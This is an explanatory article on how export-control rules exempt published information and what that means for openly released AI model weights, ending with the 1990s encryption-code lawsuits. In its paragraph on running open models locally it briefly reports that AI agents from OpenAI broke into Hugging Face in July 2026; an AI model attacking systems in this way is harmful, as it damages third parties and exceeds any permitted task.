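# Public-availability exemptions in export controls and the legal status of open model weights

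## What export controls cover and what open weights are

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software and knowledge abroad, such as missile guidance designs. States use them to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, from rivals. Most of these laws exempt information that is already public, such as the contents of a physics textbook. Some developers of artificial intelligence publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, for anyone to download. The exemption's drafters did not have such files in mind, but it now usually places a model released in this way outside export control, however capable the model is.

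### The list, the licence and the item

Every regime starts from a control list of the items whose export the state wants to supervise. The United States has two such lists. The State Department keeps one for military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the other under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry on the BIS list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first two characters identify the kind of item. In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. China's catalogue has one set of codes for technologies that may not leave the country and another for those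 that need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A licence is official permission for a particular export. An exporter does not always need one for an item on the list, because the requirement also depends on the item's destination, recipient and use. A BIS rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets requirements by both destination and use. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is American-owned. The same chips need a licence for any foreign country if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. An item that is not on the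 list can also need a licence. BIS can require one for a named transaction by sending a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

The Commerce Department controls exports of commodities, software and technology, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Commodities are physical goods. Software means programs, whether as source code, the text programmers write and read, or as object code, the form a machine runs. Technology is the information needed to develop, make or use an item, including blueprints, process sheets, manuals and what an engineer knows and could explain.

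Model weights don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. A weights file is not a physical good. Unlike a program, it contains no instructions, and an engineer could read all of it without learning how to build anything. BIS classified weights as technology when it created the first entry for them, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, along with most of the rule that had introduced it.

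### Exports without a shipment

The choice of category matters because an export need not be a physical shipment. BIS's official text of *§ 734.13 Export* covers any "shipment or transmission" out of the United States "in any manner", so an engineer who emails a design file to a supplier in Taipei has exported it. According to CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 734.15*, checked in February 2026, technology passes to a foreign person through inspection that reveals it or through "oral or written exchanges", in the United States or abroad. A foreign visitor who walks past a machine has therefore received no technology, but if an engineer explains the manufacturing process to the visitor, the engineer has transferred technology and may have needed a licence to do so if the list covers it. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* adds that this can happen in an office breakroom, through a shared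 screen on a video call, or through unencrypted files in cloud storage.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export, because the regulations treat it as an export to that person's home country. In an example from New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, an American laboratory that shares infrared camera technology with a Chinese national on its own premises may need the same licence as if it had sent the technology to China. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. For everyone else, the home country under the EAR is the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR are stricter and count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's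 *Key Definitions*. An engineer who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR.

The definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code, "but not object code". An American company may therefore let a foreign employee in California run a controlled program in compiled form, but may need a licence to show that employee the source code. If BIS had classed weights with object code, American AI laboratories could have let their foreign researchers handle them freely. BIS classed them as technology instead, so the deemed-export rule applied, and BIS had to write an exception for some deemed exports into its January 2025 control.

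### What is in a weights file

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes something of the form *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a grid of numbers, *b* is another list, and *f* is a fixed function. The numbers in *W* and *b* are the weights. Before training they are random, and the model's output is noise. Training feeds the network vast amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs become useful. The developer then saves the resulting numbers to disk.

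To run the weights file, a user also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how many layers there are and how they connect, and a program that carries out the arithmetic. For open models, both are normally public, and both are small and cheap compared with the weights, which hold the result of all the data and computing power used in training. The file is also easy to move. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A model with two trillion weights, larger than most, would take up about four terabytes, which fits on one portable hard drive.

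Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge. An incident in July 2026 shows why a company might want to. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which kept its sensitive data in house (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Users can also train the model further on their own material, which is called fine-tuning. According to an article in Just Security on American and Chinese technological power, most governments, universities and start-ups will probably adapt open models to local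 languages and legal systems because they cannot afford to train their own.

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers or those of a licensed host. Customers send questions to those servers and get answers back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another over the internet. The developer can see who is asking, refuse some requests, or turn the service off. In June 2026, Anthropic turned off two models for all its customers after the Commerce Department demanded a licence for any foreign person's access and the company found that it could not check nationalities in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

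It is doubtful that such access is an export at all. WilmerHale quotes older BIS guidance that a company renting out computing capacity exports nothing, because it does not ship or transmit "any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The guidance was about cloud computing in general, and a model's answers may raise separate questions, but the reasoning carries over to the model itself because the customer of a hosted service never receives it. An open release, by contrast, plainly transmits the model, and to everyone at once. According to an article on model outputs in Just Security, the American rules assume discrete transfers of static information between known parties. A weights file on a public server is static enough, but the difficulty is that the developer does not know who receives it.

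People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Open-source software comes with the source code, from which anyone can rebuild the program, and a licence to use, change and redistribute it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and at least a detailed account of the training data. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that open weights do not necessarily come with access to the data or unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. Licence terms vary. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model, whereas Meta's licence for its Llama models required very large companies to ask for permission. Such terms can matter to export law because the American exemption depends on whether recipients may pass the material on. Mondaq's *BIS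 Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* concluded that whether an open-weight model escaped the January 2025 control would depend on its licence.

### Why a control has to come before release

A developer loses control of model weights once they are public. It can delete the file from its own page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded, and those people can upload the file again elsewhere. They can also modify the weights and release derivative models, which a recall order would have to reach as well. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, by mid-2026 users had downloaded the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 per cent of the new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on them.

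After a model's weights are published, governments can still press websites to take the file down or restrict the chips that people need to run a large model at scale. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Takedowns and chip restrictions make a published model harder to find or more expensive to run, but they do not make it secret again. A rule meant to keep foreigners from obtaining the weights themselves therefore has to apply before the weights are first published.

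How much time that leaves depends on the developer. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Outsiders could test the model for eleven days before the release, and a government with the power to stop the release could have acted in that time. When a developer puts the weights online on launch day, an authority that wanted to intervene would need advance notice or a rule already requiring developers to apply for permission.

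### Reasons for an exemption and a reason against

The oldest argument for exempting published information is that controlling it is futile, because a licence requirement cannot stop a foreign government from reading what is already public. This argument is almost unanswerable for copies of something already published. For first publication, it also has to assume that somebody else would soon publish something as good. Opponents of controls on open models do argue this. One article in Just Security, on bans on software exports, argues that such controls would destroy open access without effectively reducing the risk from abroad. The magazine's article on technological power predicts that if American open releases were shut down, the world's developers would turn to Chinese models instead. The argument's strength depends on how close the next-best open model is in quality, which changes from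 month to month.

Another argument comes from science, where researchers publish their work so that others can check and extend it. A university with many foreign students could hardly hold a seminar if every exchange of technical information were a potential deemed export. Universities avoid this problem largely because the regulations exclude published work and research intended for publication. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells staff that most of their research involves no deemed exports, because the information is either not controlled or excluded. There is some case for treating weights the same way, since researchers who study how models behave often need the weights themselves. The case is weaker for a commercial product whose maker discloses little about how it trained the model.

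The third argument is that publication is expression, so a rule requiring official permission to publish is a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts distrust most. It is harder to decide whether model weights count as expression than it was for a magazine article or source code, because weights are numbers that no one can read.

When BIS left open weights out of its January 2025 control, it relied mainly on weighing benefits against risks, rather than on any of these three arguments. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's judgement in the rule that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". This is a much less secure basis than the other three, because a more capable model could reverse the balance.

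The main objection to the exemption is that a working tool stays dangerous when it is public. Someone who downloads a weights file has a working model and needs only a computer large enough to run it, whereas someone who reads a paper on centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuge. Uren notes that others can quickly remove whatever safeguards the developer trained into an open model. Accepting this objection does not require supporting a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, as the makers of closed models would. The objection does reveal a gap in the usual form of the exemption, which depends on whether people can freely obtain the material and not on what they can do with it.

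### Dates of the main cases

- March 1979: the US government goes to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.
- February 1995: Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sues over the licence requirement for publishing encryption code.
- December 2011: a US advisory board asks two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu.
- May 2013: the State Department tells Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take its files for 3D-printed guns off the internet.
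- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the first export control on model weights, with an exclusion for published ones.
- 13 May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will rescind that rule and, in the meantime, not enforce it, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person may use two of its models.
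- 16 October 2026: China's commerce and science ministries publish draft export controls on large AI models, with comments due by 15 November.
- 19 November 2026: the January 2025 control on model weights leaves the US list, a removal that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also records.

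## How export regimes exempt published information

Most states that control dual-use exports start from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that includes the United States, Britain, Japan and most of the EU. The group's decisions are not binding, so an entry has legal force only once a member writes it into its own law. The members published an edition of the list on 5 December 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Two notes at the front of the list exempt published information, and European law copies both closely. The United States words its exemption differently, and the wording matters most for models that developers release with conditions attached.

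### The Wassenaar notes and their European copies

The General Technology Note, which Global Affairs Canada reproduces in its guide to Canada's export control list, controls technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. It exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

"Required" has a narrow meaning here. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production methods allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding two more allows it to reach 400 MHz or above. Only those two are "required" for the controlled product. Much technical knowledge is therefore uncontrolled even if nobody has published it.

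According to EU Monitor's copy of the European version, the General Software Note exempts software that is generally available to the public, software in the public domain, and the minimum object code needed to install or run an item whose export the authorities have approved. "Generally available" means, roughly, that shops or websites sell the program from stock to anyone and buyers can install it without much help. Encryption software does not qualify for this retail exemption, but it can qualify for the public-domain one. A free encryption program may therefore be exempt in Europe even where American rules still control it.

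Both notes depend on the phrase "in the public domain". In the Wassenaar and EU lists, it means technology or software that people can obtain without restrictions on passing it on, and copyright does not count as such a restriction. This differs from copyright law, where the phrase describes a work that nobody owns. A textbook under full copyright is therefore in the public domain for export purposes, while a confidential manual is not, even if its author has given up the copyright.

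"Basic scientific research" covers only work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A study of why neural networks generalise would probably qualify. Training a coding assistant for sale would not, so its developer would have to rely on the exemption for published information.

In the EU, the notes are part of Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), published on 14 November 2025, implements the Wassenaar controls and those of four other international arrangements. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the 2025 update followed the Wassenaar list of December 2024 and left the general notes unchanged. The Regulation treats making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union as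 an export. A developer in Paris who posts a file publicly for download worldwide has therefore exported it, and if the file fits an entry on the list, the developer needs a licence unless the notes exempt it.

Even a published file may not be exempt from every control. The notes limit what the list controls, but Article 4 of the Regulation also lets authorities require permission to export unlisted items that may help a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme or, in an embargoed country, a military one. Because the notes do not mention Article 4, a government could argue that a published file is an unlisted item and can still be controlled under that article. It would have to explain, however, how licensing could keep people from getting a file that anyone can already download.

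The UK has two sets of rules with much the same content. When the UK left the EU, Great Britain kept an older EU regulation, 428/2009, and now amends its own copy. EU Regulation 2021/821 still applies in Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025). The British definition of "in the public domain" disregards restrictions that arise solely from copyright. The word "solely" could matter to a developer whose licence combines copyright terms with contractual promises.

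### Outside American jurisdiction, or inside it without a licence

The American dual-use rules apply the exemption at an earlier stage, before the exporter looks at the control list. The exporter must first determine whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If neither the item nor the activity is subject to the EAR, the exporter has no obligations under the regulations, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text current on 17 August 2026. If the item is subject to them, it may or may not need a licence.

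Most ordinary American goods are subject to the EAR but need no licence for most destinations. Those not on the control list are classified as EAR99. A company that ships EAR99 office furniture to Germany can enter "NLR", for "no license required", on its export filing. It must still check that the buyer, the destination and the intended use do not trigger a separate requirement, and BIS can add an item to the list or demand a licence by letter. None of this applies to an item outside the EAR. BIS would first have to bring the item into the regulations, normally by amending them, before it could control it.

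The Wassenaar note exempts the minimum technology a customer needs to install and maintain an approved item, such as installation instructions. But under the American version in CustomsMobile's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the same information stays subject to the EAR, and the exporter relies on a standing permission called License Exception TSU. The exporter has to meet the conditions of this permission, and BIS can suspend or revoke it.

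Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes published material from the regulations, along with the results of fundamental research, the content of catalogued university courses and the information in published patents. A separate clause excludes printed books, newspapers, sheet music and children's picture books. These exclusions apply to items, but BIS also regulates some activities of Americans wherever they are, including work related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. An American engineer who helped a foreign missile programme adapt a published model could therefore break the rules, even though the model itself could be exported freely.

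### What counts as published

Section 734.7(a) treats unclassified technology or software as published once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to 13 August 2026, lists subscriptions available to anyone who wants them, public libraries, open conferences, and posting on public websites as examples. The list begins with "such as", so other routes can also qualify. Two later paragraphs keep certain encryption software and files for making guns under export control.

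This wording dates from June 2016, when BIS redefined several basic terms in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The earlier definition, preserved in Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)'s *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, covered information that was "generally accessible to the interested public". Circulating material within an interested community, for example among the engineers in one field, counted only if the material was free or cost no more than copying and delivery.

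The current text sets no price limit, so a developer could charge for a download and still publish the model. It also no longer includes the reference to an interested community, which would have been the best argument for treating a model released to vetted researchers as published. The definition also requires that recipients be free to pass the material on.

### Research before publication

Section 734.8 separately excludes from the EAR technology or software that has not yet been published but arises from fundamental research and "is intended to be published." Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the exclusion does not depend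 on a journal accepting the work.

This exclusion is broader than the Wassenaar exemption for basic research because it also covers work with a practical aim. A university group that trains a model to design better batteries and plans to post the weights can let its foreign students handle them before release. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a supplier lends the group for the project.

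Companies have more difficulty qualifying for the exemption. If a company publishes a paper on its model but keeps the weights secret, the weights are proprietary and subject to the EAR. The weights' status is less certain if the company expects to release them but wants to finish safety tests first. Research results qualify only "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish". The clause allows prepublication reviews for patent rights, reviews for a sponsor's confidential information, and the internal procedures of federal laboratories, but it does not list a company's own safety review. If managers can still cancel the release, the weights are probably subject to the EAR until the managers commit to releasing them.

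Research voluntarily submitted to the US government for review counts as intended for publication when its release complies with the review and any resulting controls. A developer therefore does not automatically lose the exclusion by letting federal testers examine a model.

Section 734.7(a)(5) also treats some private exchanges as publication. It covers sending a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends the material to become public if accepted. Weights that accompany a paper under review might qualify as such a representation. A company that sends the same file to a prospective customer could not rely on this clause.

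### The stricter military rules

The State Department's rules for military items also exempt public information, but leave less to the publisher's decision. They control "technical data", which according to CustomsMobile includes software directly related to defence articles and excludes information in the public domain. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* quotes the start of the definition of public domain, which covers published information that the public can generally obtain. The first means of access it lists is sales at newsstands and bookstores. The definition was in section 120.11 of the 2016 Code of Federal Regulations and is now in section 120.34.

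The ITAR differs from the EAR mainly in its clause on public release in any form. According to NASA's *ITAR Definitions*, such a release must come "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency". Under the EAR, posting a file on an open website counts as publication. The ITAR definition does not mention the internet, so someone who posts military technical data without approval has to argue that another clause covers the website. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts "websites accessible to the public with no access controls", but a university's guidance does not bind the State Department.

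The ITAR exemption for fundamental research is also narrower, because it covers work at accredited American institutions of higher learning but not at company laboratories. The public-domain exclusion may not cover software, since technical data includes software but the exclusion refers only to "information". The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* notes that the two American regimes share the principle but differ in how information can become public.

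The ITAR would not normally cover a general-purpose language model, but it could cover a model that a contractor trained to guide a missile. Uploading that model's weights might not exempt the weights from control.

### Informational materials in sanctions law

American sanctions law has its own exemption, with a different purpose. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict dealings with foreign countries and persons after declaring an emergency. Congress limited that power in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, now 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), and broadened the amendment in 1994. It bars the President from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The Treasury Department's Lebanon sanctions rules, in *31 C.F.R. § 549.304*, give a non-exhaustive list of examples, including publications,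 films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds.

The Berman Amendment protects material based on its kind, whereas the EAR clause depends on how people can obtain the material. Under the amendment, an American publisher can sell an expensive novel to a reader in a sanctioned country without giving that reader any right to copy it. The President cannot repeal the amendment, because it is a statute, but BIS can change its own definition of "published" by issuing a rule. However, the amendment restricts only the emergency-powers Act, and BIS now runs its controls mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the amendment would not by itself stop BIS from controlling open weights.

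The two exemptions are linked in their treatment of software. The Treasury's narcotics sanctions rules, in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, exclude certain export-controlled items from the protected category, including software "that is not publicly available", and refer to the EAR for the relevant definitions. If weights are software, a company's closed weights are therefore unlikely to be protected. Openly posted weights are more likely to qualify, but the rules' examples are all things that people read, watch or listen to, and a court might not extend the category to a file that people run.

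That claim might not hold under a new export control. The exclusion covers items under certain controls on 30 April 1994 and items "that thereafter become" controlled. If BIS began to control published weights, the weights could lose both exemptions at once. The text refers to controls under a 1979 statute that Congress largely repealed in 2018, so a court would first have to decide whether a control under the newer statute counts.

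Sanctions also cover services. The Treasury's Iran rules exempt only material that is already complete at the time of the transaction, so fine-tuning a model to order for an Iranian customer would fall outside the exemption even if the base model was public. Stony Brook University warns its staff that sending public information to an embargoed country may still require a licence.

The table compares the six sets of rules. China's draft controls of October 2026 have an exclusion for public technology as well.

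| Regime | What is exempt | Test for "public" | Is software included? | Known exceptions and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar lists | Public-domain technology and software; basic scientific research; minimum patent information | Available without restrictions on passing it on; copyright ignored | Yes | Not binding until a member adopts it |
| EU Regulation 2021/821 | As Wassenaar | As Wassenaar | Yes | Article 4 controls on unlisted items might still apply |
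| UK rules | Broadly as Wassenaar | As Wassenaar; ignores restrictions arising solely from copyright | Yes | Separate regulations for Great Britain and Northern Ireland |
| US EAR | Published technology and software; fundamental research intended for publication; course content; patents | Available to the public without restrictions on passing it on | Yes | Certain encryption software and gun files; some weapons-related activities |
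| US ITAR | Public-domain information | Release through a listed channel, or in any form after official approval | Unclear, because the exclusion refers to "information" | Release without approval |
| US sanctions law | Information and informational materials | None in general; software must be publicly available | Partly | Export-controlled items; services and work made to order |

### Whether weights are technology or software

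Section 734.7 exempts both technology and software, so whether weights are classified as one or the other makes little difference to an ordinary open release. The classification matters more for weights that a developer keeps private or shares on conditions.

Under the EAR definitions, software is a collection of programs, and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute or convert. A file containing only weights hardly meets that definition, because it has no instructions. For convenience, some developers package the weights and the program that runs them as one executable file. That file is software in the ordinary sense, though almost all of its bytes are the same weights.

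The definition of technology seems to fit weights better, because it covers information in forms such as "models, formulae, tables". A weights file resembles a very large table, and nobody can operate the AI system without it. But the definition requires the information to be for an item, and here that item would have to be the AI system, whose value is mostly in the weights themselves. BIS avoided this problem by giving weights their own entry, 4E091.

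Weights may also be neither software nor technology. A note to section 734.3(b)(3) states that information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, apart from the rules on foreign boycotts. If weights fall into that category, even unpublished weights are outside BIS's jurisdiction, and their owner does not need the publication exemption. This reading has some support in the text, but BIS rejected it in practice when it classified weights as technology, so a developer who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

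Classifying weights as software or technology affects more than the rules on foreign employees. In Europe, the exemption for basic scientific research covers only technology, and the one for retail products covers only software. A model sold widely under a licence that forbids copying might therefore be exempt as software, but would have no equivalent exemption as technology. The classification also affects foreign companies that build on unpublished American weights. The EAR generally do not cover a foreign product if its controlled American content is worth no more than a set share of its value, 25 per cent for most destinations. A company must file a one-time report before using that allowance for technology, but not for software.

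### Three ways to post a model

Suppose an American developer puts the weights of a language model on a public website, and the model has nothing to do with encryption, firearms or military equipment. If weights are either technology or software, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) could apply. Whether the weights count as published then depends on who can get the file and what they may do with it.

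Model weights that anyone can download anonymously under a permissive licence are the easy case. They are published, and so not subject to the EAR, because section 734.7(a) lists posting on a public website as an example of publication. The MIT licence technically makes keeping the copyright notice a condition of passing the file on, but this hardly counts as a restriction. Newspapers forbid far more copying, and an open newspaper subscription is another of the section's examples. It would be odd if the upload that made the weights public still needed an export licence, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contained official guidance against that result, though the protection of a first publication is less secure than that of later copies.

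The exemption covers the file that the developer posted. If another American company fine-tunes the model and does not publish the new weights, those weights may be subject to the EAR, even though they differ only slightly from a file that anyone can download.

If a website asks for a name and an email address and then lets everyone download the model weights, the weights are probably still available to the public, much like a free newspaper subscription. If an employee reads each application and rejects some, the better reading is that the weights are not published, because the regulation's example is a subscription "available without restriction to any individual". The regulation sets no line between these cases, and it does not settle whether automatic approval that blocks a few countries is a restriction on access.

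Approved users might also share the file. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly. Section 734.7 does not specify who must make the material available, so a leaked copy arguably becomes published. The counterargument is that the developer's terms still forbid recipients to pass it on, so the material is not available "without restrictions". The person who leaked the file could also face legal trouble, since it may still have been subject to the EAR when they uploaded it.

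A single licence often limits both how a model is used and whether it can be redistributed, but these limits have different effects on whether the model counts as published. A ban on using the model for surveillance leaves recipients free to pass the file on, so the model is still published under the wording of the regulation. A term that forbids recipients to give the file to anyone else restricts further dissemination, so the model is probably not published, even if anybody can download it from the developer.

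The developer's best reply is that such a term only restates copyright. The European definitions expressly disregard copyright restrictions, and the American definition must allow them if newspapers are to count as published. This reply works only if copyright protects weights, which is doubtful because a machine produced the numbers. Without copyright, the ban rests on a contract alone and looks much more like a confidentiality agreement than a newspaper's copyright notice.

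Many licences let recipients redistribute model weights only on certain conditions, such as keeping the same terms or limiting distribution to non-commercial purposes. Section 734.7 does not address either condition. Requiring the same terms seems harmless, since the file can still reach everyone. A ban on commercial distribution rules out some ways of sharing the file, so a cautious lawyer would ask BIS before calling the model published. BIS gives advisory opinions, but under section 734.3(d) nobody may rely on one as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

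A mistake on this point has less serious consequences since BIS deleted the entry for weights on 19 November 2026. An unpublished general-purpose model that fits no other entry would be EAR99, and the developer could send it to most countries without a licence. The developer would still have to keep it from embargoed destinations and from certain companies and uses, and a new control could apply to it immediately. None of these restrictions apply to the model posted for anonymous download. A developer who screens applicants to keep out weapons researchers therefore has more export-control duties than one who gives the same file to everybody.

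## The 1990s lawsuits over publishing encryption code

Until the end of 1996, the United States listed most encryption software as military equipment, and an American who put such a program on the internet risked prosecution for exporting arms without a licence. The engineer Philip Karn, the mathematics student Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger each challenged these rules in court, arguing that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech gave them a right to publish. Two courts held that source code is speech, which is how people often sum up the outcome, but the best-known appeal opinion no longer has legal force, and no appeals court finally decided when the government may require a licence to publish code.

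### Why encryption software was a munition

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only someone with the right key can read. Governments and armies guarded the subject closely for most of its history, and much American intelligence work consisted of intercepting and deciphering foreign messages. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999) quoted a State Department official who explained the policy by saying that the spread of encryption products could make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States. The official's examples included military traffic from ships and submarines, terrorists, and drug smugglers. Encryption therefore differed from most munitions in that the government feared losing its ability to listen in, rather than physical damage.

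The State Department put encryption in Category XIII of its munitions list, "Auxiliary Military Equipment". The entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", according to the April 1996 ruling by the Northern District of California in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. It excluded some software, such as that used in cash machines and certain mass-market programs. Because the entry defined software by what it could do, it applied to a student's exercise as well as to a military cipher.

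The State Department's rules for military items, the ITAR, defined export as sending or taking a defence article out of the country "in any manner". The government treated posting a file on an open American server as an export because anyone abroad could download it. The exemption for public information applied only to technical data, not to defence articles, and neither side disputed this in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996). The munitions list included encryption software, so the code was a defence article. Publishing a program therefore did not make it exempt, although an author could publish an article explaining the cipher.

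### PGP and the printed program

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. He gave it away, a friend posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal officials then investigated for about three years whether this was an illegal export. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone, so no court ruled on whether posting PGP had broken the law. Bernstein's lawyers later filed sworn statements from Zimmermann and from a second person, whom the State Department had found in violation for posting an encryption program.

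In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government did not stop its export. PGP's makers later printed the code of newer versions too, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and compiled them into a working program. This took far more work than downloading the software, but it meant that nobody had exported it in electronic form.

### *Karn*: a book and a disk

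Philip Karn went to court over the State Department's different treatment of printed code and the same code on disk. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed the source code of several ciphers in its final part. In 1994 Karn asked the department whether he could export the book, and it replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. When he then asked about a disk containing the same code, the department classified the disk as a defence article, partly because each program was in its own file and easy to compile.

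Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal district judge in Washington, Charles Richey, ruled against him in *Karn v. Department of State*. Richey did not decide whether source code was speech. He assumed that the First Amendment protected it and upheld the control anyway, using a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally is valid if:

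- the government has the power to make it;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression; and
- the rule restricts speech no more than it needs to.

Lawyers call this level of review intermediate scrutiny. Richey found that the government wanted to control the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, not because of the ideas the code expressed. The exemption for the book supported this view, since a government that objected to the ideas would have restricted the book too.

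The exemption for printed code also weakened the government's case, because a control that anyone with a scanner can get around may provide little security. The government seems to have noticed the problem. When it rewrote the encryption rules later in 1996, it kept printed code exempt but reserved the right to restrict print that people could easily scan.

No appeals court ruled on Richey's reasoning. In January 1997 the appeals court in Washington sent Karn's case back because the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls, and Karn dropped the suit after the rules changed again in 2000.

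### Snuffle and the demand for a licence

Bernstein's case went further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he developed an encryption method called Snuffle, which uses a one-way hash function. Such a function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can practically work out the input from the string. Programmers use these functions to check files for errors and to sign documents. In Snuffle, roughly, the sender and recipient each put a shared secret key and recent parts of the message through the hash function, then use the result to scramble or unscramble the next characters.

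The munitions list controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because almost any public hash function could become the core of an encryption system. He wrote Snuffle partly to demonstrate this, and described it in an academic paper and two C programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and did not include a hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

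In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether it controlled the paper and the programs. The department answered in August that Snuffle was a defence article and needed a licence, but that a commercial product containing it might not need the department's permission. In July 1993, still unsure about the paper, he asked for a separate decision on each of five items: the paper, the two programs and two sets of instructions in English. In October the department replied that all five were defence articles.

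Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later, the State Department wrote that it had meant to classify only his two programs as munitions, not his paper. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco found it "disquieting" that the government had apparently required a licence for an academic paper for nearly two years and reclassified it only after its author went to court. Officials who decide case by case what counts as a munition can make mistakes, and a student who needs to publish may not have three years to contest the decision.

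### The district court rulings of 1996 and 1997

The government asked Patel to dismiss the suit. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, bars courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the munitions list. Patel refused on 15 April 1996, holding that this bar did not stop a court from deciding whether the licensing system itself was constitutional.

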